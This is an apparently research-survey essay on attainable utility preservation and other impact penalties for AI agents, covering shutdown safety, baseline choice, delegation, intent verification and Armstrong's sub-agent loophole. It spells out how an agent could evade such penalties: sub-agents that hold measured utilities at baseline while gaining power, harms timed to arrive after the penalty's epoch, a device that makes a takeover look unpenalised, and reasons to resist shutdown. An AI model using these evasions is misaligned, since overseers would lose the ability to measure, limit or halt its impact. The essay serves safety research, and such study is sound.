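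Turner suggested designing a species that wouldn't spread. Filan replied that this might be impossible, for example if the settlers had to be essentially human and nobody could program their DNA in advance. Turner then doubted that anyone should create such a species. Filan offered a less fraught task with the same structure: building a powerful AI system that needs continuing supervision. For the highway, Turner proposed that the agent build a self-driving car that takes only one action to start, though the car would then keep running without the agent.

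Turner argued more generally that alternatives exist. Designers would start with a tiny impact budget and raise it slowly until the agent did something useful. Even if every plan that reaches the goal has a high impact, the first to fit within the budget will be the one with the least impact. People would get the result they wanted without unnecessary damage, though perhaps in an unexpected way.

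Filan wanted to be convinced that whenever the original plan was available, an alternative would be too, and that the same would hold for similar plans. Filan also expected it to be hard to loosen the penalty enough to allow good plans without allowing many bad ones. In highway driving, for example, the agent is penalised for the crash both when it joins the highway and when it leaves, so designers would have to allow a total penalty of about twice the crash's impact. Turner's guarantee would then no longer rule out a crash, or anything else with a similar score.

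Finally, Turner said that if the agent makes a mistake, people can shut it off and do the repairs themselves. That could work for the half-built reactor if they know how to finish it and have enough time before it starts up. On the highway they would have a second or two. The species might already have left the planet, or might not listen to anyone but the agent. The reply is also weaker for more capable agents, since people will often give an agent work because they can't do it themselves.

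Designers might try to permit highway driving by weighting each possible interruption by its probability. If the agent estimated a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off during a trip, a crash with an impact of 0.9 would add only 0.0000009 to the penalty. But the agent could then reduce its penalty by making people less likely to switch it off. Its estimate would also be least reliable when people had noticed a problem it had missed. Turner's definition avoids both difficulties because it covers every interruption, however unlikely.

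### Why credit for later repairs conflicts with shutdown safety

Adding safety features to a dangerous reactor is a form of offsetting, because it cancels an effect of the agent's earlier work. Filan wanted impact measures to allow such repairs, while Turner designed AUP so that repairs never reduce the penalty. A measure that gives full credit for repairs cannot be shutdown safe. To see why, let h be a step that creates a danger, r a later step that removes it, and B the impact people will tolerate.

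1. Suppose the measure gives credit for the repair, so that I(h, r) ≤ B even though I(h, ∅) > B.
2. The completed plan is then within the limit, so the agent may choose it.
3. If someone halts the agent after h, the repair never happens, and the impact is I(h, ∅), which is greater than B.
4. The measure has therefore allowed a plan that is unsafe to interrupt.

This argument applies to any impact measure, however it calculates I. Turner listed a related problem among the open questions in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and thanked the LessWrong user cousin_it for it. Some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps, and an AUP agent seems to need convoluted workarounds to carry them out. Turner asked whether another formulation could remove this difficulty and still be shutdown safe.

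Shutdown safety rules out plans that would do more harm than people will tolerate if stopped partway through. But AUP also rules out some plans that are safe to interrupt at every point. Suppose an agent makes ten trips through a door, opening and closing it each time, and leaving the door open has an impact of 0.1. Whenever someone halts the agent, the impact is at most 0.1. But AUP penalises each of the twenty openings and closings by 0.1, for a total of 2, four times a budget of 0.5.

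A measure could instead score each plan by the impact at its worst stopping point, which is 0.1 here. This measure would be shutdown safe by definition and would allow all ten trips. However, once a plan had one stopping point with an impact of 0.4, other stopping points with impacts up to 0.4 would add nothing to the penalty. Turner penalised each action separately so that the agent couldn't reduce its penalty by undoing its work, and so that it would judge a plan the same way before starting it and while carrying it out.

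Krakovna used to favour the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but explained on AXRP in 2021 why it now seemed a mistake. Krakovna gave an example and considered it equivalent to the reactor case. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock things over or burglars may get in, so people would want it to close the door. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline is a world where the door stays open, so closing it counts as impact.

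Krakovna now preferred to compare the agent's actions with a world in which it had done nothing from the start, and so had never opened the door. This baseline permits good offsetting, but it can also encourage bad offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. To prevent that, Krakovna suggested giving the task reward for every moment the vase stays intact instead of only for the rescue.

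Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore other harms from completing the task. Some tasks are never complete. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a new reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

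They proposed using a causal diagram of the task instead. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase staying intact, but could undo other effects, such as the open door. They could describe this only for tasks with a distinct goal state. Even if the method worked perfectly, the shopping trip would not be fully safe to interrupt, because an agent halted on the garden path would leave the door open.

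### Repairing accidents

Filan's other main objection concerned harm that the agent hadn't planned. AUP compares each step with doing nothing from then on, so after an accident its baseline includes the damage. Suppose a valve sticks while an agent is watering a greenhouse, and the flood will reduce the agent's attainable utility from 0.8 to 0.2 unless the agent closes a second valve. AUP gives a penalty of 0.6 for closing the second valve and no penalty for letting the greenhouse flood.

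Filan wanted a penalty to keep the world within the narrow range of conditions in which people thrive, and therefore to measure impact against normal conditions rather than the world's current state. Filan compared the problem to a robot that learns to walk by copying people. A small mistake puts the robot in a position those people were rarely in, where it has less information about what they would do and so makes larger mistakes. Filan didn't think AUP would amplify errors, but thought it would preserve errors that a good method would correct.

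Turner replied that an agent that has just caused an accident probably has a faulty model, and should stop and let people clean up. If it couldn't predict that people would dislike what it did, there is little reason to trust its next action. An agent that gets credit for repairs might also keep doing and undoing things without limit.

Filan agreed that an agent should do nothing if it infers from people's attempts to shut it down that it has done something bad. But people may take a while to understand what has happened, and many accidents don't show that the agent's model is wrong. An agent can correctly estimate that an action has a 1 per cent chance of going badly and still be unlucky. A part can break, or an earthquake can strike the engineers who supervise the agent. Filan thought the agent should still try to limit the damage in such cases.

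Filan's objection is stronger here than in the case of planned repairs, because it doesn't conflict with shutdown safety in the same way. A measure could reject every plan with a dangerous beginning and still let the agent deal with dangers it had not expected. Turner's reply is good advice for an agent that has misunderstood its situation, but it doesn't justify penalising an agent for closing the valve when it understands the flood.

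Filan suggested comparing what the agent has done with a world in which it had done nothing since it was first switched on. In the greenhouse, the agent would then receive no penalty for closing the valve and a penalty of 0.6 for letting the flood happen. But this comparison could also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Turner had raised a similar worry about relative reachability, since an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could once reach. Suppose people see the flood and decide to switch off the agent. If it had never acted, they would have had no reason to switch it off, and its attainable utility would still be 0.8. Shutdown reduces that to 0, so the agent would treat being shut down as worse than the flood.

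### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues argued that a baseline should represent a policy that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Inaction is usually such a policy for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent that must control something continuously, such as a car on a highway. The stepwise baseline is especially prone to this problem because it measures inaction from the agent's latest position. Even if the car was parked when the agent started, once it is on the highway the agent's actions will be compared with doing nothing, which would lead to a crash.

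They suggested that experts could design a safe default policy to replace inaction, though this would take time and wouldn't always be possible. They thought researchers needed to solve this problem before they could use impact penalties for continuous control.

A safe default could also recover some of the plans that shutdown safety rules out. Let σ be a routine in which the car slows down, pulls over and parks. The condition for being able to stop after step k would become

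I(a₁, …, aₖ, σ) ≤ B.

Ordinary highway driving would meet this condition at most moments. But the result applies to a real shutdown only if the off-switch starts the routine instead of cutting the power, and the car's controller keeps working until the routine ends. A safe default would therefore help when people deliberately stop the agent, which was Turner's first reason for wanting shutdown safety, but might not help if the computer crashed.

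Lindner and colleagues also criticised the assumption that the agent does nothing after the action it is evaluating. Under this assumption, an agent that considers jumping cannot include its landing in the forecast. They proposed basing the forecast on the agent's current policy instead. This would greatly reduce the penalty for jumping and highway driving, but it would remove the basis of Turner's argument for shutdown safety. A juggler's policy is to catch the bomb, so the forecast would show no explosion, and the penalty would no longer cover what happens if someone stops the juggler after the throw.

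In the AXRP interview, released a few months after the survey, Krakovna still had no good answer to which baseline to use. One possibility was to reset the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, but Krakovna thought this felt "a bit hacky". The one-step formula in *Conservative Agency* involves no prolonged inaction, so the penalty for joining a highway is small while the agent can still steer. But as the thrown-bomb example showed, Turner's argument for shutdown safety doesn't apply to that formula.

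## What does an agent leave running when it stops, and does the penalty count it?

A penalised agent can leave behind anything from a painted wall to another agent. The long-term penalty counts all of it, but only by how much the agent expects it to change attainable utility by a fixed date. Whether something is still running on that date makes no difference in itself. The penalty also tends to favour plans that hand the work to a machine that needs no attention, because such a machine does no harm when the agent stops acting. The machine also keeps running when people switch the agent off.

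### What can outlast an agent

Suppose an agent that looks after a small farm paints the barn one morning, and someone switches it off that afternoon. The paint is a finished effect, so there is nothing to stop, and people who dislike the colour can only repaint.

The agent also lit a bonfire of hedge clippings, which will go out when the clippings are gone. It's often easier to let a process that ends by itself run out than to stop it early. However, such a process can be both dangerous and impossible to stop, like the juggler's bomb in mid-air.

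An electric pump is filling a pond in the lower field. It will run until someone turns it off, it breaks or the power fails. To stop it safely, people have to find the switch and know whether anything depends on the pump, such as fish in the pond.

A program in the farm office buys feed whenever the stock falls below a tonne and books a lorry for each order. Ending the program prevents new orders, but lorries already on the road keep going and the bills still have to be paid. To stop everything, people would need a record of what the program had started, and of anything those things had started in turn.

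Finally, the agent built a helper to keep foxes away from the hens and left it to choose its own methods. The helper is a sub-agent with a goal, so it can adapt to obstacles, including people who want to turn it off. Stopping it raises the same questions as stopping the original agent: whether it will let people switch it off, whether its half-finished work is safe, what it has started, and whether anyone can undo what it has done.

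AUP's formula does not include these distinctions. If the paint, the pump and the helper would each lower attainable utility by 0.02 by the time of measurement, each adds 0.02 to the penalty.

### The self-driving car

The long-term penalty assumes that the agent does nothing after each action, so work that needs constant attention looks disastrous as soon as it starts, and work that needs no attention looks safe.

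An early reader of the 2018 proposal imagined a car driving down a narrow tunnel that opens into an intersection. The reader thought a penalty suited to the tunnel would make the car shut down as it approached the intersection. Turner replied that an agent with a chauffeur's goal wouldn't bother driving down the tunnel. It would probably build a self-driving car that takes one action to start, and the passengers would still arrive if the agent then did nothing. Turner added that this works only if the agent predicts that starting the car will have a low impact and won't make people more or less likely to shut the agent down.

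Turner gave Filan the same answer about highway driving. Filan concluded more generally that an AUP agent might create a successor to carry out a plan with low overall impact, and then do nothing itself. Filan called it "somewhat unfortunate" that the successor "wouldn't be as interruptible as the original agent".

This is a serious drawback, because people wanted shutdown safety so that they could halt work they had begun to distrust. Once the car is on the road, they can safely switch off the agent that built it, because the agent is no longer doing anything. But to end the driving, they have to stop the car itself. The agent checked what would happen if it stopped acting, but nothing required it to check what would happen if someone cut the car's power at full speed.

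The way AUP adds up penalties makes delegation even more attractive. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argued that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being that successor, because AUP doesn't depend on who is to blame. That is plausible if the successor does lasting damage. But AUP penalises the agent separately for each of its own actions, whereas a single penalty for starting a machine covers everything the machine does afterwards. In the earlier example, the agent received a total penalty of 2 for ten trips through a door. A device that opened and closed the door ten times, and left it closed, would add nothing to the long-term penalty beyond the penalty for building and starting it.

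Turner had already seen the difficulty when drawing up the sixteen requirements. If a measure penalised each of a self-driving car's movements separately, an agent could hardly build one to take someone to work. But if agents could build any device they liked, they could also build one that, at the press of a button, saved a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. Turner was unsure where to draw the line. An agent might build a helper to defeat the measure, but the chauffeur leaves a car running without any such motive.

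### A furnace cooled by hand or by machine

Suppose an agent has to bake clay pots in a furnace that will set the workshop on fire unless something keeps it cool. The penalty covers one goal, whose attainable utility is 0.9 if the agent leaves the workshop alone and 0.1 after a fire. The agent can cool the furnace by hand, or it can install an automatic cooler before lighting the furnace.

| Step | Attainable utility if the agent then does nothing | Long-term penalty |
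|---|---|---|
| *Cooling by hand* | | |
| Start the furnace | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Each round of cooling | 0.1 | 0 |
| Turn the furnace off | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *Automatic cooling* | | |
| Install the cooler | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Start the furnace | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Cooling by hand has a total penalty of 1.6, which falls on the first and last steps, as in highway driving. Automatic cooling has a penalty of 0.05, because the cooler takes up some space and the furnace uses fuel. The total budget is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, so the agent can use only the automatic plan.

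The automatic plan is the right choice by Turner's definition of shutdown safety. If someone switches off the agent while it is cooling the furnace by hand, the workshop burns down. Under the automatic plan, attainable utility is still 0.85 after shutdown, but the furnace keeps burning. People who pressed the off-switch because they were worried about the furnace will find the furnace as hot as before.

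The penalty even gives the agent a slight reason to leave the furnace burning after the pots are done. Turning it off would raise attainable utility from 0.85 to 0.88, which adds 0.03 to the penalty, while leaving it on adds nothing. The agent will turn it off only if its own goal rewards this enough to outweigh the added penalty.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more dangerous case. An agent driving a car accelerates along a straight road towards a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light, and the car will keep its speed if the agent does nothing. The agent's forecast includes the collision when it accelerates, so it receives the penalty then, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so running over the pedestrian adds no penalty, but braking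 probably would.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo an effect it has started, as with the open front door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends the baseline that Krakovna came to prefer, a world in which the agent never acted. With that baseline, turning off the furnace in the workshop would reduce the penalty, because 0.88 is closer to 0.9 than 0.85 is, but the problem of bad offsetting would remain.

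*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it ensures that not acting carries no penalty. But an agent that leaves a machine running is also not acting, so the machine can keep running without further penalty.

The penalty sometimes favours a furnace that stops over one that burns indefinitely. Suppose the agent could fit a free timer that turned the furnace off after one firing. Attainable utility would be back at 0.88 when measured, so the long-term penalty for the whole plan would be 0.02 instead of 0.05. The timer would therefore reduce the penalty by 0.03, or 0.06 after dividing by the budget of 0.5. An agent that valued further pots at more than 0.06 would leave the timer out.

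### What the penalty covers

Under the long-term penalty, an agent must forecast what a machine will do before starting it and include the expected effect in the penalty. The agent therefore can't escape the penalty for destruction by having a machine do it. If the forecast is accurate, the effects of whatever the agent leaves running stay within the budget, on average, until the measurement date.

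Because the penalty uses an average, a small chance of disaster can add little to it. If the cooler had a 1 per cent chance of failing and causing a fire, the expected attainable utility after starting the furnace would be 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.8425, and the penalty for starting it would rise from 0.03 to 0.0375. The workshop's owner might think a 1 per cent chance of losing the workshop deserved more weight.

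The penalty also does not ensure that a process ends. A furnace that burns for decades but makes little difference to anyone's plans can incur a smaller penalty than a bonfire that scorches a field and goes out within an hour.

The penalty also doesn't ensure that people can stop the process. AUP measures the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability, but the agent's ability is a poor guide to theirs once the agent has been switched off. Suppose the furnace's controls need a code that only the agent knows. When the agent calculates what it could achieve at the measurement date, it assumes that it will be there to enter the code, so the lock adds little or nothing to the penalty. But if people have disabled the agent, nobody can turn the furnace off.

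Giving an agent zero attainable utility once it is off doesn't solve the problem of what it leaves running, because that utility is zero whether or not people can turn off a furnace the agent left on.

### Effects that arrive too late

The calculation also covers a limited period. It assumes the agent stays idle until the end of the hundred-year epoch, then estimates how well the agent could achieve each goal over a further period, called the attainable utility horizon. Turner makes this horizon at least as long as the epoch.

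An early reader pointed out that a short horizon would be dangerous, because an agent that can plan further ahead than the penalty extends can choose actions whose consequences arrive after the penalty stops counting. Turner's long horizon leaves less room for this, but the calculation changes when the epoch ends. Until then, it assumes that the agent stands idle while its machines run. Afterwards, it assumes that the agent does everything it can to achieve the goal being measured, which may include stopping those machines. Harm in this later period therefore counts only to the extent that the agent couldn't prevent it, and harm after the horizon doesn't count.

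The penalty therefore covers less long-term impact as the epoch nears its end. Turner listed this as one of the proposal's flaws and asked how much agents would delay their actions to exploit it.

Suppose an agent buries drums of chemical waste that will leak after thirty years. A leak would reduce attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.3, but repairing the drums beforehand would reduce it by only 0.01.

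- If the agent buries the drums in year 10, they leak in year 40, while it is imagined to be idle. The long-term penalty is 0.6, which exceeds the budget of 0.5.
- If the agent buries them in year 80, they won't leak until year 110. At the end of the epoch in year 100, the agent could still repair them, so the penalty is 0.01.

The penalty therefore won't stop the agent from burying the drums if it waits. If people switch it off in year 90 and don't know about the drums, the leak in year 110 does the same damage as it would have done in year 40. The one-step penalty doesn't help, because it also assumes the agent will be available to make the repair. One of Turner's test agents waited in a similar way on a small scale, crossing a dog's path only near the end of its plan, when the penalty covered little further idle time.

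An agent could also use up resources without causing any measured loss. Turner asked what would happen if it consumed everything except what it needed to achieve its goals within the horizon. With a hundred-year horizon, for example, it might leave only a hundred years' supply of ore in a mine. Turner thought ImpactUnit, the measured impact of making one paperclip, might deal with this, but wasn't sure.

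Processes can accumulate even if each one stays within the budget. At the end of each epoch, the record of past penalties resets, and anything still running becomes part of the baseline for the agent's next actions. An agent that leaves a furnace burning in one epoch can start the next with a full budget.

Extending the epoch without limit would probably leave the agent idle, as explained earlier. Turner also considered a moving window, in which the agent always plans the same length of time ahead, but suspected that this would be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent would judge the same plan differently as time passed. It might begin a plan and then reject the second half because the window had moved to include some new harm. That would be a problem for an agent whose plans are supposed to be safe when left half-finished.

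In a third approach, people could commit to shutting down any agent that resumed acting after a long period of inactivity. Since AUP penalises an agent for making its own shutdown more likely, resuming would incur a large penalty. Turner asked how far this reasoning could be trusted. It requires someone to be watching decades later, and the agent to believe that they will be. Shutting the agent down after it has buried the drums would leave them in the ground, so the commitment works only if it deters the agent beforehand.

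The inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues have no single measurement date, so an agent couldn't gain by waiting for one. But they give distant effects very little weight. With γ at 0.99, a permanent loss of 0.8 that began 500 steps after the agent's action would add only about 0.005 to the penalty, because 0.99 to the power of 500 is less than 0.007. The penalty for a furnace whose lining failed after 500 steps would therefore be almost the same as for one whose lining never failed.

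### Turner's check on intent

An agent could deliberately exploit these limits by using some mechanism to delay an effect until after the epoch, or even until after the attainable utility horizon. Turner called this "impact shunting". To prevent it and other ways of gaming the penalty, Turner proposed intent verification, the safeguard that might stop an agent from building a reactor's containment first.

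The check penalises actions that don't make the agent's own goal more attainable, such as building a device whose only purpose is to delay an explosion. In its simplest form, it compares each action a with doing nothing:

Qₑ(a) > Qₑ(∅)

Here Qₑ is the best expected score on the agent's own goal by the end of the epoch, ignoring the impact penalty. If an action doesn't satisfy this condition, the agent receives the prohibitive penalty of 1.01.

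The check should catch a delay that the agent adds on purpose, provided the calculation treats each small action separately, but it misses a delay that comes with the cheapest way of doing the job. If thin drums leave more money for making pots than thick ones, buying them serves the goal and passes the check, even though they will leak after the epoch.

Turner expected the self-driving car to pass a weaker form of the check. It would pass the simplest form only if it let the agent achieve more than it could by driving. Likewise, installing the automatic cooler makes the goal more attainable if it frees the agent to shape more pots. If the agent could make just as many pots while cooling the furnace by hand, the cooler fails the check, and the penalty is too high for the agent to carry out its plan.

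The check may also make the end of the epoch more of a problem. A reader asked Turner about an agent in a fully predictable world, with a plan that would work equally well at any time. Starting now wouldn't make the goal more attainable than waiting, so the check would penalise the first step until the last moment the plan could still succeed. Turner agreed, but didn't expect such situations to be common. Where they did arise, the agent would act just when the long-term penalty covered the least idle time.

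Turner recognised that the simple check might not work for large actions. For example, "go to the store and buy food" could include building a device along the way and, as a whole, still serve the goal. Turner therefore suggested considering only the actions that an agent without a penalty would choose, or nearly choose, for the same goal. The penalised agent would in effect follow that agent's best plan until the impact became too high, then stop partway and leave running whatever the plan had already started. An agent whose only goal is to make pots has no reason to plan time to shut down the furnace.

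Turner thought it better for the check to be too strict than too lax. That makes sense when the forbidden actions are attempts to cheat, but here a strict check also forbids tidying up. Fitting a timer to the furnace doesn't produce more pots, so it incurs the penalty of 1.01. Turning the furnace off by hand once the pots are finished incurs it too, unless the designers included that in the goal.

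## Can an agent avoid the penalty by building a sub-agent?

In principle, an agent can avoid much of the AUP penalty by building a sub-agent to acquire power that the agent itself would be penalised for acquiring. AUP measures what the original agent could achieve, and a well-designed sub-agent can become very powerful without changing that. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explained how in a series of posts in early 2020. If people switch off the original agent, the sub-agent keeps running.

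### Why Turner expected sub-agents to count

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner claims that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one. The claim came out of an earlier dilemma about which changes to penalise an agent for. An agent penalised for every change in the world would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything, but if it were penalised only for what it did itself, it would have a reason to get others to act for it. AUP avoids this dilemma because its penalty doesn't depend on who caused a change.

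The penalty works for destruction by a sub-agent, since the forecast includes any damage the sub-agent will do, but it works less well for power. An agent's attainable utilities rise when it gains power itself, but a sub-agent's power raises them only if the sub-agent would use it on the agent's behalf.

Turner published the proposal on LessWrong as TurnTrout, and readers soon asked about this gap. One asked what AUP would do about an agent that made copies of itself without an off-switch, so that people would need longer to shut them all down. An agent that is off scores zero on every goal even if its copies are still running, so the heavy penalty for disabling its own off-switch doesn't apply to making a copy without one.

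Another reader imagined a world with three goals, A, B and R. The agent's goal is R, which is so complex that it has hardly any weight in the penalty. The agent can already achieve A and has no influence over B. It builds a powerful helper that pursues R but would switch to A if the agent asked. The agent can still achieve A and can't affect B, so the penalty stays low however powerful the helper becomes.

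### The hidden sub-agent and the hundred-step device

A third reader described a sub-agent whose only purpose is to hide. The agent releases it onto the internet, which has no downside for the agent, and it spreads through the universe while cancelling every effect the impact measure would detect. It takes only resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the output of distant stars.

Turner replied that releasing such a sub-agent would change what an arbitrary agent could achieve from that position. The agent would gain ability if it could take control of the sub-agent and lose some if it couldn't. The reader answered that the sub-agent could replace whatever it took, give anyone it had hindered exactly enough help to compensate, and surrender its resources without resisting.

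Turner then turned to intent verification. A sub-agent that only hides is no use to the agent, so the check would stop the agent from building it. But the reader thought a sub-agent could hide and also be slightly useful. It might even be an unrestrained maximiser that limits its own impact because the first agent could not otherwise create it. Turner tentatively answered that building agents that share its goals would help an agent with almost any goal, so doing this should incur some penalty, and the agent might do better to do the job itself. The risk that people would disapprove and shut it down might also deter it.

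A comment on TurnTrout's post described a device that makes a long plan look free. Suppose an agent could seize control in 100 steps, and would do this first whatever its goal. Normally each step brings control closer than doing nothing would, and the one-step penalty counts the difference. So the agent first builds a device that will set it back by one step if it goes 100 steps without pausing. At any point it now has two options:

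- It can do nothing once and then carry on, which wastes a step but doesn't trigger the device.
- It can carry on without pausing, and lose a step to the device.

The agent has control after 101 steps whether it acts or pauses, so its attainable utility is the same and no step of the takeover incurs a one-step penalty.

The long-term penalty would still be above zero. It is calculated as if the agent goes idle after each step, so in most of the comparisons the device never goes off, and an agent that has completed sixty steps is closer to control than one that has completed fifty-nine. One step makes a small difference over a hundred-year horizon, but the paperclip that Turner uses as a unit is also small. Intent verification should also catch the device, because building it doesn't advance the agent's goal.

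Turner and Armstrong had already disagreed about how much that check can do. Turner designed it partly to stop the agent from using a machine that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it observations that keep its attainable utilities constant. Armstrong described a similar scheme with a sub-agent and argued that the check could not distinguish it from honest restraint. For example, an agent might ask a vending machine for one paperclip, and the machine might ask whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Answering "yes" gets the agent fewer paperclips, so this step works against its goal, but it is exactly the restraint that designers want. Turner replied that a plan can fall short of the maximum and still consist of steps that are better than doing nothing, but left open how far this holds.

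### Armstrong's two corridors

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives the most complete version of the argument. A robot in a grid earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The penalty is based on the robot's ability to get a robot to a red button, which is not supposed to increase.

Rewards shrink by a factor γ with every turn of delay. A robot d moves from the red button therefore has an attainable utility of γᵈ for that goal. The robot starts eight moves away, so its baseline is γ⁸. Suppose first that the penalty covers only gains in ability, measured against a world in which the robot never acted:

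Penalty = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

Armstrong leaves γ open. Setting it at 0.9 makes the baseline about 0.43.

Two corridors lead to the blue button. The long one takes 28 turns and never comes within eight moves of the red button, so it carries no penalty, but the delay cuts the reward to about 0.05. The short one passes within one move of the red button, which would raise the robot's attainable utility to 0.9, or 0.47 above the baseline. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the robot takes the long corridor.

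However, parts for a second robot are lying beside the first. Once built, the second robot can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns. If building it takes five turns, the reward is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, more than four times the reward for taking the long corridor. Building the second robot gives a higher reward than the long corridor as long as construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

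The sub-agent passes one move from the red button, but the first robot is still eight moves away. The first robot's attainable utility therefore stays at 0.43, and the penalty is zero. If the sub-agent would obey an order to step onto the red button, the first robot's attainable utility would jump to 0.9. The first robot avoids this by building a sub-agent that will not obey that order.

The first robot also has to avoid a penalty while it is building. It assembles the sub-agent without legs, installs a fixed program and attaches the legs last. Under this program, the sub-agent does nothing until it sees that the first robot is not doing its best to reach the red button, and then acts freely within certain limits. Attainable utility is calculated as if the first robot were doing its best to reach the button. The sub-agent would then stand still, so the value remains γ⁸. In reality the first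 robot never heads for the button, so the sub-agent is soon free to move.

The penalty still prevents the sub-agent from pressing the red button. If the sub-agent pressed it, the first robot could achieve the red-button goal by waiting, and the robot's attainable utility for that goal would climb towards 1. So if the red button blocked the short corridor, the sub-agent would have to take the long one. However, the penalty was supposed to stop the robot from becoming *able* to press the button, and it only stops the sub-agent from pressing it.

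*Appendix* (2020), an earlier example in Armstrong's series, illustrates this difference. Alcoves along a corridor permanently give any robot that enters them the power to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty keeps the first robot away from the alcoves, but the robot builds a sub-agent that goes straight into one and teleports to the blue button.

### When the penalty covers losses too

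AUP penalises losses of ability as well as gains, which makes it harder to avoid the penalty by building a sub-agent. In another of Armstrong's grids, the robot has to give its own legs to the sub-agent. It was 15 moves from the red button and can't reach it without legs, so its attainable utility falls from γ¹⁵ to 0. An independent sub-agent can't make up for this loss. The first robot still can't get the reward if the sub-agent stays away from the button, and if the sub-agent presses it, the reward is used up and the ability is lost a moment later.

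A sub-agent can restore the first robot's attainable utility to its baseline by obeying one particular order. Suppose, as before, that the baseline is eight moves. The sub-agent stays close enough to reach the red button on request, but makes sure that doing so would take eight turns. The first robot's attainable utility is then exactly γ⁸, the baseline value, and the robot never makes the request. Armstrong compares this to spending your cash as it comes in while keeping a bank card, so that you never hold much money but could always get some.

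The same idea extends to a penalty with many goals. Suppose the sub-agent has disabled the first agent, with its help, so that it can only wait or ask for something. For each goal u, let V₀(u) be the baseline attainable utility. The sub-agent needs

score on u if the first agent waits ≤ V₀(u) ≤ score on u if the first agent asks for u.

The sub-agent can then promise to answer each of the first agent's requests with just enough help to bring the score to V₀(u). Every attainable utility matches its baseline, so the penalty is zero. Since the first agent never asks for anything, the sub-agent never has to keep its promises. In the most extreme version, the first agent sits in a box inside the sub-agent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

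Turner's full proposal covers so many goals that a sub-agent would have to balance an enormous number of promises at once. It would also have to make up for the materials used to build it. Armstrong acknowledged that these are heavy constraints but thought an intelligent sub-agent could satisfy them, since a person had already worked out how to do it in simple cases. Any useful plan is likely to incur some penalty, so building a sub-agent is worthwhile if it incurs less than the alternatives. The grids show that the loophole exists but give little idea of how capable an agent would have to be to use it against a large set of goals.

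### Which penalties a sub-agent can defeat

The result depends on both the baseline and what the penalty measures. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), another of Armstrong's posts, shows that every measure fails if it compares the agent's latest action only with doing nothing at that step. Once the sub-agent exists, the first agent does nothing for ever, so the two sides of the comparison are identical and the penalty is zero whatever the sub-agent does. The first agent can also avoid a penalty for building the sub-agent. In the grid, it programs the sub-agent to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns the first agent could still set off for the red button, so its attainable utility doesn't change.

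| What the penalty measures | Baseline: the agent skips its latest action | Baseline: the agent never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a long list of facts about the world | Defeated | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's ability, as in relative reachability | Defeated | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's ability, as in one half of AUP | Defeated | Mostly defeated |

Penalties on losses still work with the second baseline because the two agents together can do at least as much as the first could do alone. If the first agent has lost no ability, neither has the pair. The same isn't true of gains, because the pair may have gained a great deal of ability even when the first agent has gained none.

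The first column assumes no waiting period, so it describes the one-step formula in *Conservative Agency* but not Turner's long-term penalty. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objected that this penalty was never designed to catch delayed effects without inaction rollouts. With rollouts, the forecast made while building the sub-agent includes the sub-agent's later actions. Armstrong replied that rollouts move the penalty from the first column to the second once the sub-agent exists. In the teleporter example, the sub-agent could no longer press the red button without penalty, but it could still learn to teleport.

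Turner's claim about successors is therefore half right. Under the long-term penalty, an agent is penalised for the damage its sub-agent will do to the listed goals, but not for the power the sub-agent will hold.

### Why the penalty loses track of power

The agent calculates attainable utility by estimating how well it would do if its own goal changed but the sub-agent's didn't. It treats the sub-agent as a fixed part of the world, whose responses it knows because it wrote the program. A commenter on *Appendix* suggested this explanation, and Armstrong agreed that it was part of the answer.

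The agent's ability is then no longer a good stand-in for people's ability. If a sub-agent takes over a city's power stations but promises the first agent as much electricity as before, the first agent's ability doesn't change, even though people can do far less.

An agent can also reduce the penalty without a sub-agent. In Armstrong's general statement of the problem, the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. If the robot in the two-corridor grid could lock its steering so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself. It would pass beside the red button, but its attainable utility for the red button would never rise because it couldn't turn towards it.

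### What the off-switch does afterwards

If a sub-agent holds the first agent's attainable utilities steady, the measured impact is zero at every point where someone might interrupt the plan, so by this measure no plan could be safer to interrupt. Turner's assumption that a disabled agent is much like an idle one is also correct here, because the first agent is already idle. For the same reason, switching it off changes almost nothing, and the sub-agent, which has the power, may have no off-switch.

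Switching off the first agent can also remove the last restraint on the sub-agent. In a comment on *Appendix*, Armstrong wrote that the sub-agent has the same goal as the first agent, including the penalty, which still refers to the first agent's abilities. In the two-corridor grid, the sub-agent avoids the red button only because pressing it would raise the first agent's attainable utility. Once the first agent is off, its attainable utility stays at zero, so the sub-agent could press the button without penalty.

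If the penalty also covered losses, measured against a world in which the first robot never acted, shutting that robot down would lower its attainable utility from 0.43 to 0. The sub-agent would then have a reason to stop people from using the first robot's off-switch.

### Proposed repairs and what they cost

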